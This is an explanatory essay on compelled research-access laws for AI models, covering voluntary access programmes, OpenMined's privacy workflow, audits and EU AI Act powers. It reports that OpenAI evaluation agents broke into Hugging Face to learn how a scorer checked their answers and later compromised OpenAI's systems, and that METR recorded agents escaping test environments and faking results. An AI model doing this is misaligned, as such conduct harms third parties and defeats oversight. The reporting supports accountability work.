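# Laws that compel AI model owners to admit vetted researchers

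## How outsiders study a closed AI model, and who can refuse them

A compelled research access law requires the company behind an AI model to let approved outside researchers study it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes a similar duty on very large online services, and the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) in the United States would do the same for social media companies. Most outside research on AI, however, depends on access that companies grant voluntarily and can refuse, limit or withdraw. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) propose legislation as a backstop for when a company turns down important research. Whether such a backstop is needed depends on what outside researchers can already do and who can stop them.

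### Weights, interfaces and what researchers want to see

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, examine its workings and train it further. The model owner is the company that holds the weights and decides who may use or inspect the model.

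Some owners publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. These models are called open-weight. Owners of closed models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, keep the weights on servers they control. Outsiders use a closed model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its reply. Both routes pass through the owner's servers, where the owner can record, filter, slow down or block the traffic.

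A model's replies are the easiest data for outsiders to get. A researcher who suspects that a model gives men and women different career advice can send it thousands of paired questions and compare the results. This requires only black-box access, which means the researcher sees the model's outputs but not how it produced them. White-box access also lets the researcher inspect the model's weights and internal computations, for instance to trace which parts of the network were active when it gave a false answer.

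Neither kind of access reveals how a model affects the people who use it. To study that, a researcher needs user logs, the records of what people typed and how the model replied. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for private data analysis, calls logs the gold standard of evidence in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. It argues that a tester who prompts a model through an API is only guessing how the public will use it. Owners can study their logs whenever they like. For example, Anthropic has used its in-house system Clio to analyse over a million conversations with Claude.

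Other projects need fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. A safety researcher might use it to test whether a model's refusals survive a small amount of hostile training. An owner can offer fine-tuning through an interface without revealing the weights. Other researchers want models that are not on sale. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, reports that the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price in late June of that year, and guesses that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Researchers may also need documents. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists design decisions and governance controls among the things a rigorous inquiry could require.

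*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* combined a review of published studies with interviews of AI researchers. It found that a lack of access to relevant models often limits research, and that the access researchers need varies greatly by research area.

### The voluntary routes in late 2026

The simplest route is to pay for access. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says researchers can open an account and start using the company's standard models without contacting anyone. The owner decides beforehand which models to sell, in which countries, and for which uses, and it can also close the account. Safety researchers risk this because testing a safeguard often means asking the model for what the usage policy forbids. OpenAI tells researchers who believe it has suspended them in error to appeal through its own help centre.

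Filters can limit a researcher's access even while their account stays open. In the comments on the forum post, one researcher who works on strategy and conceptual questions reported that Anthropic's Fable model blocked their work fairly often over about five days of use, although much of that work was reviewing documents.

Company researcher programmes make this ordinary access cheaper. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work on any of its publicly available models. It reviews applications four times a year. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says the company checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit the programme's objectives and research priorities. Anthropic also usually gives $1,000, for work on safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it reserves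 the right to reject any application for any reason, without explanation.

A successful applicant to either programme gets the same models as a paying customer, under the same rules. Anthropic says its programme excludes nonpublic models and fine-tuning, and exempts nobody from the usage policy. A researcher who needs an exemption must be working closely with an Anthropic employee, who can then start an internal approval process. Researchers who specialise in breaking a model's safeguards can apply to a separate bug bounty scheme.

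Larger schemes work in much the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a programme to give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). This helps scientists use AI in their work but does little for those who want to study the model itself. Anthropic's programme for scientists awards credits "in its sole discretion", according to the company's *AI for Science Program Rules*. Even the Anthropic Fellows, whom the company funds and mentors for four months of safety research, mainly use open models and public APIs, on projects aligned with the company's priorities. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers and described them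 as the gatekeepers of their own access programmes, a description that also fits the programmes of 2026.

Deeper access goes to a few specialist evaluators under agreements with the owner. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose. One participant in the forum discussion cited METR's public statement that OpenAI had given it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, for testing before release. Another wrote that Apollo Research, a similar organisation, had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. The owner may also influence what an evaluator can say about its access. A METR staff member was asked whether METR could complain publicly if a company denied it the access it needed. They answered that METR usually raises such matters in its evaluation reports, but that in this case "it would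 depend on our agreement with the lab". They thought it would be unreasonable for a company to block publication of METR's work without a good reason.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter in reply, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for the arrangement. By mid-October Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with a pilot in which staff from four organisations became "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers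 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers considered this far less than Altman had promised. Two similar offers had led to different arrangements within two months, and neither offer obliged the company that made it to go further.

The remaining route is through government institutes, which several countries have set up to test leading models or help others test them. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that outside experts would take part in security testing before release. Harrington and Vermeulen found a year later that the British and American policies on researcher access were all non-binding. Where an institute relies on a voluntary agreement, the company can refuse to sign it or later withhold a model, and the institute cannot compel access.

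A government can put pressure on model owners in ways a university cannot, and it may also be starting to control which researchers get access. One commenter on the forum post wrote that outside researchers seeking a nonpublic model might now need government approval, and called this extremely new. An institute's access does not extend to other researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that no single body should do all outside research, because it would become a bottleneck and could not supply the necessary range of expertise.

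### OpenMined's workflow

Owners have reason to be cautious, because logs contain private conversations and weights are valuable enough to steal. Once a company hands over a copy of either, it has little control over how the copy is used, even with a contract. An older solution is to bring the researcher to the data. At the US government's statistical research data centres, for example, approved researchers enter a secure building without electronic devices and write their analysis at a supervised computer. Staff review the results before releasing them. An API lets researchers work remotely, but it supports only the kinds of question its builders anticipated.

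OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets the researcher write the question as a program and sends the program to the data. The owner first sets up a server on its own infrastructure and loads it with the material for study, such as a user log, along with a mock version that has the same columns and data types but invented values. The researcher opens an account on the server, downloads the mock log, and writes and tests code on it, so at this point nobody outside the company has seen a real record.

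The researcher then submits a proposal with the question and the exact code to answer it. Someone at the company reads the code, tries it on the mock data and decides whether to approve it. The reviewer may ask for changes, and OpenMined expects some discussion with the researcher. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and the researcher downloads only the result.

In the sample code in OpenMined's published tutorial, the owner runs the researcher's program on the real log, looks at the output, and only then accepts the request by releasing the result. An owner who follows the tutorial therefore knows the result before deciding whether the researcher may have it.

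The simplest version of the system also requires the researcher to trust the owner, who could load a doctored log because the researcher never sees the real data. OpenMined acknowledges this and proposes more elaborate versions that would make cheating very difficult. Some use secure enclaves, protected hardware that can prove which code it ran. The British government's AI safety institute has tried one with Anthropic.

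### The Dailymotion pilot

The workflow was first tested on social media companies. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A New Zealand government report later found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Governments, technology companies and civil society groups responded by forming a coalition, the Christchurch Call, and committed to examining whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards extremist material. They then spent a long time negotiating how outsiders could study those algorithms. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to pay for technology that might make such study possible, and OpenMined built it. The UK government's profile of the project, *OpenMined*, records that by November 2023 the system was running at LinkedIn and the French video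 platform Dailymotion, with four outside researchers submitting queries.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by OpenMined staff, reports that Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations. Each video had an internal "suggestiveness score" that combined signals of violence and sexual content. The researchers proposed to examine how that score related to how much Dailymotion's algorithms promoted a video, and they sent their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run.

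Beers and Toner summarise the finding as showing that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the company used three algorithms. The main one, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two handled only videos that scored below 0.5. They infer from this that the company separated the material on purpose, to protect brands or to comply with regulation. They may be right, but establishing a motive would take evidence beyond recommendation records, possibly internal documents.

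The main algorithm gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos, compared with 25% for the top 10% of content under LinkedIn's AI ranking system. Dailymotion, which hosted the pilot, allowed the researchers to learn this less flattering result too.

The pilot was small and examined recommendation records from companies that had agreed to take part, but it showed that outsiders can learn something substantial about a commercial algorithm without seeing the data behind it. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the arrangement spared the researchers legal liability, since they never held the underlying data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a later use of the same procedure, in which an outside evaluator analysed a language model's training data, again with the developer reviewing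 the code.

The researchers needed the companies' cooperation throughout. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than its real data, which had many extreme values, so code that worked on the mock data ran into trouble on the production server. The researchers had to make further requests to learn what the real data looked like. LinkedIn used software to limit how much the answers could reveal about individuals, while Dailymotion's data governance team checked every query by hand. It approved the query about suggestive videos but was not obliged to. Beers and Toner point out that in all the deployments up to that time, the owner could reject any question.

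## What counts as a compelled research access law

A compelled research access law removes an AI model owner's power to reject research questions. Researchers must still apply and pass vetting, but once a regulator or independent panel approves a project, the owner must provide the access it needs or face a penalty.

Several recent AI laws and bills also require companies to give outsiders access or more information. They are easy to confuse with research access laws because they mention audits, evaluations and verification. Seven questions help tell the two apart.

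1. Who owes the duty? Laws on advanced AI usually set a threshold of size. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known by its bill number, SB 315, keeps its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.
2. Who may claim access? It could be a government agency, a firm under contract to the owner, or any researcher who passes vetting.
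3. What must the owner open? Possible answers run from a policy document to user logs, a model without its safeguards, or the weights.
4. For what purpose? An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan has no reason to ask how its chatbot affects teenagers. A research law has to leave room for questions that its drafters did not think of.
5. Who approves the researcher and the project? Under voluntary access the owner does. Under compelled access a vetting body does.
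6. On what grounds may the owner refuse? It needs some way to object to a request that would expose private conversations or help a thief copy the weights. But if it can refuse whatever it considers confidential, and nobody can overrule it, the access is voluntary again.
7. What happens if the owner disobeys? Someone has to be able to bring a case and win a fine or an order. Under SB 315 only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties.

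The core test, which combines several of these, is whether a researcher whom the owner did not choose can pursue a question that the owner did not approve. Otherwise, the owner could pass over its critics or turn down awkward questions. The question must also be the researcher's own. Someone who enters a company to answer another person's question is doing an inspection, which may be very useful but is different from research. Finally, the researcher must be able to get the necessary material. A paid account is not enough if the project needs user logs or weights.

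The research access rules in Article 40 of the DSA meet this test, and PATA would too if Congress passed it. The measures below deal more directly with AI models, but none of them meets the test.

### Safe harbours and disclosure

A safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans when they test a system in good faith. That may be all a researcher needs for black-box work. But the owner still decides what researchers can access, so a safe harbour doesn't help someone who needs user logs or an unreleased model.

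American researchers do not yet have much of a safe harbour either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the security-research group disclose.io, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them already law. It found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in any of them, or in the federal FRONTIER Act. The two existing federal protections are limited. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research, but its policy gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. An exemption in copyright law lets researchers get around technical locks, but expressly provides no defence under other laws. The Copyright Office was taking comments on renewing the exemption until late September 2026.

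The group is mainly concerned about people who use AI models to test other systems, such as a client's network. It wants each state bill to say that it does not require developers to restrict such work. Companies could then no longer cite the law as a reason for blocking researchers, but they could still block them. Such blocks can hinder even the victims of an attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The platform's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines.

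California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is a disclosure law and does not compel research access. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Members of the public, including researchers, may report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a researcher who doubts a statement in a company's framework has no right to see the test results behind it. The law may still help researchers work out what to ask for.

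New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. It exempts accredited colleges and universities from developers' duties when they do academic AI research. This exemption helps a university that trains its own large model, but it doesn't give universities access to other developers' models.

### Audits and outside evaluations

Illinois went further than California by requiring third-party audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

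Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

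This is a legal duty to admit an outsider, but for a narrow purpose. The NYU centre notes that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own published framework, and does not evaluate what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The centre also warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, for example where a company promises only that it "may" seek outside expert input.

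Other researchers get little from the audit beyond the published report, which the company can redact to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The state may not get much more, because DLA Piper found no provision that gives any Illinois state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The Massachusetts proposal, part of an economic development bill, would let outsiders examine the models themselves. The amendment that sets out the scheme, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to commission an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would assess how far the models can automate AI research, judge whether the company's own risk report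 is rigorous and complete, and state where it disagrees. The evaluator would also publish its own report, subject to limited redactions, whereas in Illinois the company publishes the auditor's report.

OpenAI opposes the proposal and Anthropic supports it. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. As Fowler's comparison suggests, the Massachusetts evaluation would give deep access, which is attractive to a researcher because the evaluator could reach the company's unreleased models. But the developer would hire the evaluator, and the law would set the list of topics the evaluator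 must cover.

The proposal may also never become law. The House version of the bill contains no AI provisions, and the two chambers were still negotiating on December 3, 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the session ends on January 5 (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a more elaborate system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to undergo an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

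To get a licence, the organization would submit its proposed methods to the department and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could then demand timely access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the report would have to describe any serious limit on what the organization could see. A developer that denied access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. The government could also order extra assessments at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding or after a serious incident.

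The FRONTIER Act's enforcement is about as strong as a research access law would need, but the bill fails the test because the developer hires the verifier and every assessment concerns the control of catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and disclose.io found no hearing scheduled a month later. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If it passed, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, which could undo the Illinois audit and block the Massachusetts evaluations.

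Another bill, before the New York State Senate, would have a state office accredit verifiers from 2029 and set the level of access that developers must give them. This would stop developers from negotiating for less access, but they would still hire the verifiers.

### Government testing and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, companies can submit new models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing before release. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way writes that this testing is voluntary and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work. He wants Congress to make the testing mandatory, with either CAISI or licensed private verifiers doing it. Even mandatory testing would not create research access, because the examiners would only assess whether a model is safe to release.

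President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, led to a framework for government dealings with AI companies, but the framework was still unpublished four months later. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could reduce outside scrutiny by keeping American models from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Nothing public about the framework suggests that an independent researcher could use it to demand access to a model.

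The government can restrict a model without any such right, as it did that same month. On June 12 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions but, according to Sexton, never explained why or what had changed to make the model safe. Outside researchers had no way to check the grounds for either decision.

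The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to compelled research access. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself if it cannot tell from the documents whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

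These enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, did not change the wording of Articles 91 and 92 as the Commission proposed it in November 2025. It dealt mainly with other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk uses.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version of the model with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who test it responsibly.

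This is better for researchers than the company programmes described earlier, because the signatory has to publish its criteria for judging applications. But the signatory still applies those criteria itself, and a rejected applicant cannot have a vetting body approve the project over the company's objection.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the outsider | Whose question | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
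| Safe harbours | None in ten state AI bills or the FRONTIER Act | Nobody; researchers use the access they have | The researcher's | No, the owner need not open anything |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside researcher enters | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Owner | Set by law | No |
| Massachusetts evaluations | In negotiation, December 2026 | Owner | Set by law | No |
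| FRONTIER Act | Sent to House committees, July 2026 | Owner, from licensed bodies | Set by law; government can order more | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and CAISI testing | Order issued June 2026; CAISI testing voluntary | Government | The government's | No |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Commission | The Commission's | No, but closest |
| AI Act Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Owner, by published criteria | Systemic risks named in the Code | No |

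### An auditor whom the owner picks and pays

Suppose an Illinois auditor reports that a developer broke its own safety plan, and the developer has to publish the finding. The law has then forced a closed company to let an outsider look inside and to reveal something it would have preferred to keep quiet. The auditor may also have read internal documents that few academics will ever see. One could reasonably ask why this should not count as compelled research access.

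The fee is not the main obstacle. SB 315 also makes large developers pay the state's costs of running the law, and that does not make the state agency their contractor. If a regulator assigned the auditors and billed the developer, the developer would be paying for someone it had not chosen. The Massachusetts amendment leaves room for something similar, since developers would pay evaluators directly only if the state had not arranged other funding.

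The developer's power to pick its auditor matters more, because it can avoid the firm most likely to embarrass it and, after a harsh report, hire a different one the next year. SB 315 forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but neither rule prevents this. Sexton raises the same concern about the FRONTIER Act, warning that verifiers paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps if the system is badly designed.

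The bill includes safeguards against this problem. A verifier could lose its licence if it had approved a model that turned out to be inadequately controlled and had not flagged the weakness. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Massachusetts would also require evaluators to declare their independence in writing to the state's attorney general, who could publish ratings of them. With safeguards like these, it might matter little which verifier a company picked for a routine compliance check.

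Research depends heavily on what a particular person thinks to ask. A psychologist who suspects that long conversations with a chatbot make some users' delusions worse cannot study this through an audit of catastrophic risks, even if the auditor is honest. In Illinois, the company even writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. A law that requires an audit by someone the owner picks and pays therefore doesn't count as a research access law. A law under which the state assigns the auditor wouldn't count either if the auditor could only check compliance.

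The FRONTIER Act offers outside researchers one limited route to access. A licensed verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to an organization with special expertise, possibly a university laboratory that the developer would never have invited. The developer would then lose some control over who gets access. But the laboratory would have the verifier's duties and would be working on the verifier's assessment, so it could not pursue its own project.

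### An independent expert whom a regulator appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. For example, it could ask a university computer scientist to find out whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The company would not choose the scientist or approve the question, and it would risk a large fine if it denied access. To the company, this would seem much like compelled research access.

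However, the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, what to investigate and whom to appoint. A scientist who wants to investigate the same thing but has no appointment has no way to apply for access and no refusal to appeal. Evaluations are also limited to compliance and systemic risk, which would exclude much ordinary social science. Confidentiality rules cover what an appointed scientist learns, so the scientist may be unable to publish it.

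Researchers have one way to prompt the Commission, through the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company when the panel needs it for its own work. The Commission may decline in either case, but a panel member with a good question about systemic risk still has a route to compulsory powers that no American researcher has under the measures above.

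Article 92 fails the strict test because it gives the right of access to the Commission. It already includes the legal power to make a company open its model. To become a research access law, it would also have to let outside researchers propose evaluations, require that the proposals be judged by published criteria, and allow the researchers to publish their findings.

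## The case for compulsion, premise by premise

Shevlane made an early proposal for compelled access in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a leading example of a closed model. He recommends structured access, in which outsiders use a closed model through the developer's interface and lose access if they break the rules. He adds that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study those models. The two ideas conflict slightly, because a developer that can cut off criminals can also cut off researchers who criticise it.

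Beers and Toner start from that control, specifically the owner's right to approve or deny each question put to OpenMined's system. They argue that better privacy technology has weakened the owners' usual excuses, so lawmakers can now address researchers' legal position. They want safe harbours for people who test models, and legal backing for important projects that owners would rather decline.

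The two proposals would cover different cases, because Shevlane's duty depends on how widely people use a model, while Beers and Toner's depends on whether the owner has turned down important research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal research prototype led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A duty limited to widely used models would not have covered the prototype. Beers and Toner's backstop might have, if OpenAI had refused to let anyone study it.

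Researchers at Stanford made a milder recommendation to the US government. According to NTIA, they proposed that the law mandate access to evaluate models but make it subject to the provider's consent, which would preserve the provider's right to approve or deny access.

The case for a backstop rests on four claims:

1. Independent research produces knowledge that the public needs.
2. Owners refuse or shape the research that matters most.
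3. Owners can give access safely.
4. A legal duty would produce more good research than it deters.

The claim that owners refuse or shape important research is the hardest to establish, because a refused project leaves no results to examine. Much of the case for compulsion depends on this claim, since a legal duty would add paperwork and produce little new knowledge if owners already admit awkward projects.

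### What outsiders find out

OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It then invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a different motive. The agents had found a way to generate valid answers within hours of setting up a shared message board, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

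This affects what a company should fix, because securing the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack. OpenAI might have worked this out without outside help, since its investigation was still under way. But Forlini notes that the company did not learn of the break-in until a week later, which gave the public some reason to want a second opinion.

Outsiders can also compare companies that would not normally show each other their internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents will act against the companies that use them. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or faking results.

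Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues more broadly for this kind of work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She expects scientists outside the industry to help it strike a different balance between speed and safety, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from moving fast. Cotra works at METR, which would benefit from more demand for outside investigations, but her proposal would also make METR's mistakes easier to spot because other scientists could check its evidence.

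The public also needs answers to more ordinary questions, such as whether a company's protections for children work. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. The same question applies to chatbot companies' protections for children, which a researcher would probably need usage records to evaluate.

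Researchers can study open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, so a sceptic could argue that they should study those instead. Open-weight models may be enough for general questions, such as how a neural network represents a false statement. But researchers can't use them to learn how one company's private safeguards behave or what people typed into its chatbot. The Hugging Face investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents, which no open-weight model could have replaced.

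Users can also give researchers copies of their own records, a method called data donation. A British taskforce report by Boutopoulou and colleagues recommends it alongside other routes to social media data. Data donation would work for chatbots too, but volunteers may differ from other users. For example, someone whose chatbot has fed a delusion may be less likely to donate the conversation.

### How owners limit research

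There is little public evidence that developers refuse access outright. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded in 2024 that developers' control over access let them favour research that matched their own priorities or was less commercially threatening. This conclusion concerns what developers could do and is not a record of what they did. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that AI companies often deny full access to organisations they have no relationship with, but she gives no examples. She also argues that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, and that this influences the questions they ask.

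There is better evidence that owners limit the research they do allow. METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR did so "in a relatively short time" and gave the model only simple supporting software. METR expected that o3 could score higher if testers put in more effort. A rushed test tends to make a model look less capable, and so perhaps less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI may simply have been in a hurry to release o3, but the effect on the result would be the same.

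OpenAI also set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation could cover. METR lists several topics that were out of scope, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Before the investigation, METR had called for inquiries that trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. Without that work, the investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but could say much less about how OpenAI came to train agents that would do it.

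Redaction is another limit. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers could not check many of its reasons. A research access law might not change this much, since it would probably also let owners protect genuine trade secrets, but it could give someone other than the owner the final say on what counts as one.

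A footnote in the Hugging Face report gives the most direct evidence that voluntary access can affect criticism. In it, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. A doctoral student hoping for more API credits would have more to lose than METR if they criticised a company, and would have less standing to complain.

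Owners also have power over the employees who deal with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three reject this account, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. Because the facts are disputed, the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats outside research. But evaluators depend on help from employees, and a law that protected only the outsiders would leave those employees exposed.

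### When the access ends

Social media companies have a longer history of voluntarily giving researchers access, and some later withdrew it. In 2021 Twitter, now called X, started a research programme that let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month. It closed the programme in 2023 and moved researchers to its standard paid tiers, where a million posts cost up to $5,000 a month, according to *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026). The new prices ended many projects, including Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow how posts spread on its platforms.

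Burnat and Davidson found that both companies still gave commercial partners extensive access, so concern for users' privacy can hardly be the only reason for restricting researchers. They argue that platforms restrict research as they come to rely more on AI, but their evidence is mainly that the two happened at about the same time. One of their examples doesn't fit well, because they link the end of X's free access in February 2023 to its chatbot Grok, which X did not launch until that November.

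Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are a harder case for supporters of compulsion, because the company worked closely with outside academics and the results appeared in leading journals. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. Yet in *Independence by permission*, his 2023 assessment in *Science*, he argued that it should not be a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. They also depended on Meta's staff to understand its complicated data, and could not ask for things they did not know existed.

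### Critical findings under voluntary access

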